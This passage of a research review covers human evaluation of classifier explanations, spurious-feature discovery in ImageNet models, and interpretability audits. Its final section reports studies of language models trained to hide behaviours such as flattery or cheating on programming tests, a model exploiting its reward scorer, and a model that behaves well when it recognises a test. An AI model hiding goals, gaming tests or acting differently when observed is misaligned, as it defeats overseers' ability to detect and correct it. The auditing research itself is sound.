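A test set that is half errors favours explanations that make people suspicious. Let $q$ be the share of the classifier's answers that are right, $A$ the share of right answers that people accept, and $R$ the share of wrong answers that they reject. Then

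$$\text{accuracy}=qA+(1-q)R$$

The bird classifier is right 88.6 percent of the time. At that rate, the one-species group would have scored about 83 percent and the five-species group about 76 percent, while a person who accepted every answer would have scored 88.6 percent. Showing several species raises overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less than about 71 percent of the time. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, and a missed error may do more harm than an unnecessary check. For someone whose job is to find a model's faults, rejecting 49 percent of errors instead of 22 percent probably matters more than overall accuracy.

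If neighbours persuade because the search selects them for resemblance, then more typical examples of the predicted class should persuade less. Ford and Keane (2025) provide this test in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, where they asked 98 non-experts to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The other saw the three images from that class that were closest to a typical version of the digit in the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

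The typical images resembled the new image less, and people who saw them were better at noticing errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with wrong answers was 2.49, compared with 2.83 for people who saw the nearest neighbours. Agreement with right answers hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). This supports the explanation based on resemblance and shows that examples from a single class can help people notice mistakes if the examples are typical enough. But every participant saw examples, so the study can't show whether nearest neighbours were worse than no explanation.

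### Keeping or changing an answer

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people identified birds on their own, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answers. Asking for their own answers first was meant to separate the influence of the AI's advice from mistakes they would have made anyway. The AI was right in 7 of the 12 trials, about as often as the participants.

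| Explanation | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Changed a wrong answer to follow right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Two nearest neighbours | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Two neighbours with heatmaps | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People shown neighbours followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate than people without an explanation. In 10 of the 12 trials, both neighbours belonged to the suggested species, although Casolin and colleagues did not restrict the search to that species. Participants therefore mostly saw the kind of one-sided evidence that the bird study with several species had tried to avoid. The averages are fairly uncertain because people varied widely and each made only 12 decisions.

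The neighbours had no labels, which may have mattered because participants could not see whether the AI had been wrong on similar cases. In an earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed participants two examples with their true labels and the AI's predictions. When the AI had got both examples wrong, participants had a strong sign that its new answer might also be unreliable. They found that examples supported appropriate reliance better than feature-importance explanations.

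### Predicting the classifier and judging the image

Predicting what a model will do is closer to what someone studying a unit does. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 online workers to judge whether each photograph was about baseball and then to predict a classifier's answer. The workers learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. Each worker saw three blocks of 20 photographs. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which often belonged to the other category.

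In the last block, people who saw neighbours correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for people who didn't. The neighbours clearly helped, but someone who always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14, because it was right on 14 photographs in every block. Neighbours improved predictions when most of them belonged to the category the classifier would choose, and made predictions worse when few did.

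The neighbours may also have changed how people saw the photographs. The group shown neighbours judged 98.9 percent of the photographs correctly in the first block, before the neighbours appeared. Their accuracy then fell to 92.4 and 93.4 percent, while the other group stayed at about 98 percent. For two photographs, the group with neighbours scored 73 and 56 percent, compared with 99 percent for the other group.

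Glasgow and colleagues suggest that participants had begun to see the photographs more as the classifier did. Participants may instead have mixed up the two questions and given their prediction of the classifier's answer as their own opinion. Either would be a problem for someone checking a model's answers, because the check depends on independent judgement. The researchers chose photographs whose neighbours would often be misleading, so the fall would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

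### What people say they prefer

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they mocked up four kinds of explanation for three of the app's real answers, two of which were wrong.

- Heatmaps marked the important parts of the photograph. Opinions were mixed, and many people complained that the heatmap simply covered the whole bird.
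- Examples were similar photographs of the species that the app had named. Interviewees found them easy to understand, but many thought them uninformative.
- Named concepts, such as "long beak" or "black feathers", came with numbers showing how much each counted for or against the answer. Most people liked these, though some found the numbers overwhelming.
- Visual *prototypes* linked boxed parts of the user's photograph to similar parts of known birds. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees named these as their favourite.

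Interviewees mainly complained that the examples did not show which features the app had used. One said, "This kind of tells you nothing." They preferred explanations by parts because experienced birdwatchers identify birds that way and teach others to do the same.

The named concepts are the closest counterpart to labels for units. In the interviews, several people found phrases like "white body" too general and wanted birdwatchers' terms, such as "wingbar". Others wanted a written description next to each visual part, because they could not always tell what a boxed patch of feathers was supposed to show.

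Twenty interviews about mock-ups can't show which explanation would have made people more accurate, and other evidence suggests that preference is a poor predictor of accuracy. According to Casolin and colleagues, participants in a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues often found feature-based explanations easier to use but were more accurate with examples. Some of the interviewees worried about being persuaded, and one thought that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would harm people trying to learn about birds.

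### Retrieved examples compared with text

Text can also make people rely too much on an AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites similar results but also evidence that text can help people recognise untrustworthy news. It describes contrastive information as one way to reduce over-reliance, for example by pointing out where an explanation and the AI's answer disagree. As with pictures, people may need to see some evidence against the answer.

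In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) gave 136 people a bird identification task. Some participants received written explanations and others received example images, and some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the wrong explanations reduced accuracy, especially among non-experts. Casolin and colleagues add that example images were particularly deceptive when they conflicted with the AI's suggestion. People may have treated poor examples as a sign that the AI was wrong.

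Morrison and colleagues did not compare text and examples directly, because the two did not contain equivalent information. A sentence can name the marking that separates two species, whereas someone looking at a photograph has to work out which marking matters. *Imperfections of XAI*, a companion paper on the same experiment, found that the effect also depends on a person's cognitive style, in a way that varies with the kind of explanation. An average over all participants could therefore hide opposite effects.

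Incorrect explanations may do harm even after they are removed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone, a danger the Merlin user had foreseen. People's own judgements also declined in the baseball study, but here the incorrect text affected people even when they could no longer see it.

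Retrieved examples look more useful when they serve as reference material and do not have to justify an answer. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists graded liver cancers before and after seeing the five most similar slides that a search system could find. Accuracy rose for all four:

| Pathologist | Before | After |
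|---|---|---|
| First early-career | 44% | 72% |
| Second early-career | 48% | 92% |
| Mid-career | 56% | 72% |
| Senior | 56% | 88% |

These gains are much larger than any in the studies of lay people, perhaps because pathologists know which details to compare. But the percentages are all multiples of four, so each pathologist probably graded only about 25 cases. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second look. The pathologists became more confident on every task, which would be a disadvantage if the retrieved slides were misleading.

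## Examples and labels in the search for model faults

Someone checking a model for faults has a harder task than the people who judged one bird photograph at a time, because they have to find out what the model relies on across thousands of inputs, often without knowing what to look for. The best evidence that exemplars can help comes from work on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many of the classifiers described so far.

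### Sorting 5,000 pairs of classes and units

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for spurious model features without guessing in advance what they might be. They started from the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, because earlier work suggested that people find the units of such models easier to interpret. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these units' activations. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of unit $j$ for class $i$, and $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation on images that the model assigns to that class, then

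$$\text{importance}_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

is the amount the unit adds to the class's score on average. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each class and asked crowdworkers about each pair of class and unit.

The workers saw the five images that most activated the unit among those the model assigned to the class. Heatmaps marked where the unit responded, and synthetic versions of the images exaggerated whatever it responded to. Another panel described the class with a definition, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs. The workers then decided whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of class and unit. The researchers classed the pair as spurious if at least three workers chose a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise.

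In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the first study from 232 classes to all 1,000, for a total of 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. They found at least one spurious pair for 357 classes, including 15 for which all five pairs were spurious. The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "Alpine ibex".

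The heatmaps matter a great deal here because all five exemplars come from one class, so nearly all of them show the object. Five pictures of ibexes on mountains fit "ibex" as well as "mountain". In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmaps show that a unit responds to the ground and not to the water or sky. In another, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and only the exaggerated image reveals that the wires matter.

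A second crowd study tested whether the five exemplars fairly represented each unit. Singla and colleagues took the 260 images of the class that activated the unit most, about a fifth of the class. Of these, they showed workers 15 with heatmaps, including the five with the lowest activations. For 95.26 percent of the pairs, most workers judged that the heatmaps all focused on the same attribute. This held for 96.48 percent of core pairs but 86.83 percent of spurious ones, so about one in eight of the reported faults failed this check.

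The check covers more of the activation range than top exemplars do, but only within one class. It also can't show whether the classifier would make mistakes if the spurious attribute were missing. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for noise in any of the core regions. Across all classes, however, the two kinds of noise reduced accuracy about equally in each model they tested.

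### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Relying on context is not always a fault. A flame is good evidence of a matchstick, even when the flame hides the stick. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for *harmful* spurious features, which are enough to make the classifier name the class when the object is absent.

They examined mixtures of neurons instead of single ones. For each class $k$, they calculated how much every neuron contributes to the class's score, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most among the class's training images. The score for an image $x$ becomes

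$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of combination $l$. Each combination gives one number per image, so it can have exemplars like any other unit.

A machine learning researcher examined ten combinations per class. For each, the researcher saw the five training images with the highest values, their heatmaps, and a synthetic image that an optimiser had produced from plain grey. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues say real images are enough in principle to identify a spurious feature, while the synthetic image helps to judge how harmful the feature is.

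They then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that contained the feature without the object. Four classifiers all labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and plants "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still output "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder can therefore be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", so the fault is in the models, not the explanation.

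The search also showed that "bird feeder" is too narrow a label for this unit. Many of the retrieved pictures were of red flowers, and parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate such flowers. The top training images had suggested feeders, and the flowers became obvious only in a different set of photographs.

The earlier method missed these faults. It reported no spurious features for freight cars or koalas, and none of the five units it selected for hummingbirds revealed the feeder. The same features mislead the classifier that Singla and colleagues examined, so the difference between the models does not explain the omission. Feeders are fully visible in only about 15 percent of the hummingbird training images, and the units with the largest average contribution tended to show similar pictures of the birds themselves. The workers were never shown exemplars of the feeder, so the omission was not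 due to their misreading them. They saw only 5,000 of the roughly two million possible pairings of 2,048 units with 1,000 classes.

However, the newer method found fewer spurious features overall, partly because its definition is stricter. The two projects also used different models and examined different numbers of units.

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the features into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. They measured how often a classifier gives a real image of the class a higher probability than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The classifier used to find the features scored 0.630, and a much more accurate one trained on the same data scored 0.882. These scores probably exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because a photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four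 classifiers had already misclassified it. The scores show that the faults are real, but they don't measure how often a typical photograph of a bird feeder causes an error.

### Faults that users did not suspect

The ImageNet workers answered a specific question about each unit the researchers had chosen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a less guided situation, in which a person receives a finished model and has to decide whether it is reliable.

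The faulty models were trained on images in which one class had an added signal, either a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal.

The researchers tested one kind of explanation that lists training images, ranked by how much each influenced the model's answer on a given image. Like nearest neighbours, these lists explain a single decision rather than a unit. In tests on X-rays, when a faulty model was given a tagged image, the list included more tagged training images, which would be a useful warning. With untagged images, the researchers could not distinguish the faulty model's rankings from the normal model's. Their measure was fairly coarse, since it counted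 only how many of the top training images belonged to the same class as the image being explained, so a person might notice a difference that it missed.

The researchers therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate models that identify dog breeds. The ratings ran from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model for use) to 5 (definitely would). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

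| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw ranked training images gave normal and faulty models the same median rating, with or without a warning. They were more cautious about both kinds of model than people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the ratings of faulty models, but without a warning the median was still 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations let unwarned participants reject a faulty model, and that only concept scores let warned participants do so.

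Medians on a five-point scale leave out much of the detail in the ratings. People who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the normal one, which suggests that the ratings are noisy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues, more optimistically, that some explanations of this kind may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations.

The contrast with the ImageNet studies probably depends on who chooses the images. A person using ranked training images has to start from an image that contains the fault. If a share $s$ of images contain the tag and the person examines $n$ images at random, the chance of seeing at least one tag is

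$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 5 percent of the images had the tag (an invented figure), a person looking at ten random images would have about a 0.40 chance of seeing at least one tagged image, and would then have to realise that the tag matters. If a unit responds to the tag, its exemplars would mostly be tagged images, because the search covers the whole dataset. But this works only if such a unit exists and someone looks at it, as the bird feeder example shows.

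The ImageNet workers also had an easier question, because they had to say whether a highlighted patch belonged to an object, not whether a fault was serious enough to reject the model. Heatmaps can't mark every fault. Adebayo and colleagues found the blurred background hard to detect even when they tested for it directly, and Singla and Feizi warn that their own method may miss signals with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race.

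### Searching for units with words or pictures

Nobody can look at the exemplars for every unit in a large model, so Dreyer and colleagues made them searchable. Their system, SemanticLens, searches the same averaged exemplar vectors from which it chooses labels. About 30 exemplars are enough for an average to settle. A query $q$, which can be a phrase or a picture, also becomes a vector. The search returns the unit with the highest value of

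$$s(q,\vartheta_k) - s(q_0,\vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_k$ is the average vector for unit $k$, $s$ measures similarity, and $q_0$ is an empty query that corrects for units that resemble almost anything.

A search for "person" in a ResNet-50 found one unit that responds to hijabs and another that responds to people with dark skin. The classifier used the second unit to identify steel drums, which could cause unfair errors. A search for "watermark" found units that respond to text printed over photographs. Dreyer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found such units largely by chance.

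These searches can find only what someone thinks to look for, so Dreyer and colleagues also look for units that match nothing on a prepared list. For the class "ox", some important units matched none of the expected concepts. The exemplars of three of them showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tend to appear with oxen in the training images. Once the researchers had recognised these concepts in the pictures, they could add their names to a list of spurious concepts and compare every unit with it.

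An important unit that responds to a spurious concept does not necessarily cause errors. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained one of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, but no ox, and the classifier had little trouble telling them from real pictures of oxen. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among its top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The classifier relied to some extent on spurious or background concepts in all 26 ImageNet classes studied, but it is hard to know how many of these would lead to mistakes without a similar test for each class. Removing suspect units may also fail to correct a fault. A melanoma detector was still highly sensitive to rulers, plasters and reddened skin after the group removed 40 such units.

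Any error in the exemplars also affects the search. The invented picture of a cat in a carton had a vector closer to "cat" than to "carton", so the carton unit would be easier to find by searching for "cat" than for "carton". People who control a model can also deliberately change its units' exemplars while keeping its accuracy.

### What auditors of language models read

Audits of language models rely more on words. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. People can therefore use auditing tools to find a hidden fault, but we cannot tell from the number of successful teams whether they succeeded because of labels, exemplars or other evidence.

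Sheshadri and colleagues made such exercises repeatable by using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

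One additional tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the most active SAE features at each token, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme. The output shown in the paper consists of labels. The tool helped little with any type of model. The best tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many different texts, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

Labels did help in one case. A group of models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. Labels about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts on the same model.

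In another case, accurate labels did not help the agent find the fault. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool reported a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. The label also has an obvious harmless interpretation, because an honest model needs to represent the format of programming problems too.

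These results concern an AI auditor, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is unclear whether current methods for examining a model's internals are enough to catch the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

Comparing two versions of a model can make labels more informative, because the auditor can ignore features common to both. Some researchers select the SAE features whose activations increased most after further training. For each feature, they read the top 20 examples from chat data and the top 20 from pretraining data. Using two datasets also guards against the kind of error that relying on a single collection of texts caused with BERT.

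Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an audit that compared versions in this way. Over the course of training, four SAE features had become more active on tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Their labels include "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic suspected that these features, and six others, helped the model to recognise that it was being tested, although the connection was not always obvious from the label. For example, one of the six was labelled "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

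To test the idea, Anthropic suppressed the features, along with four related directions in the model's activations, on 100 such prompts. Without suppression, the model said more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the features or directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, at most 8 or 9 percent of the time. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned tests and never led to misbehaviour.

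A feature might produce this result because it represents ethical behaviour as well as tests. Anthropic regards this as less likely, partly because it saw no sign of this in the "feature visualizations", a term that usually means a page of activating texts when applied to SAE features. If so, labels summarised what the features were thought to represent, and exemplars helped to judge a competing explanation. Exemplars are limited evidence here because a second meaning can appear only in texts that activate the feature more weakly, and Anthropic does not claim to have ruled out that explanation.

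In later audits, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which need no exemplars. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' verbal descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed it by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

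AI agents used the same method to investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had built. They found the cause of its misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could sometimes do so without access to the model's training data.

Because the descriptions often contain false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look mainly for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens. They also check their conclusions with other methods. In one test, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An analysis of which SAE features influenced the answer supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. However, this check also depended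 on the feature being labeled correctly.
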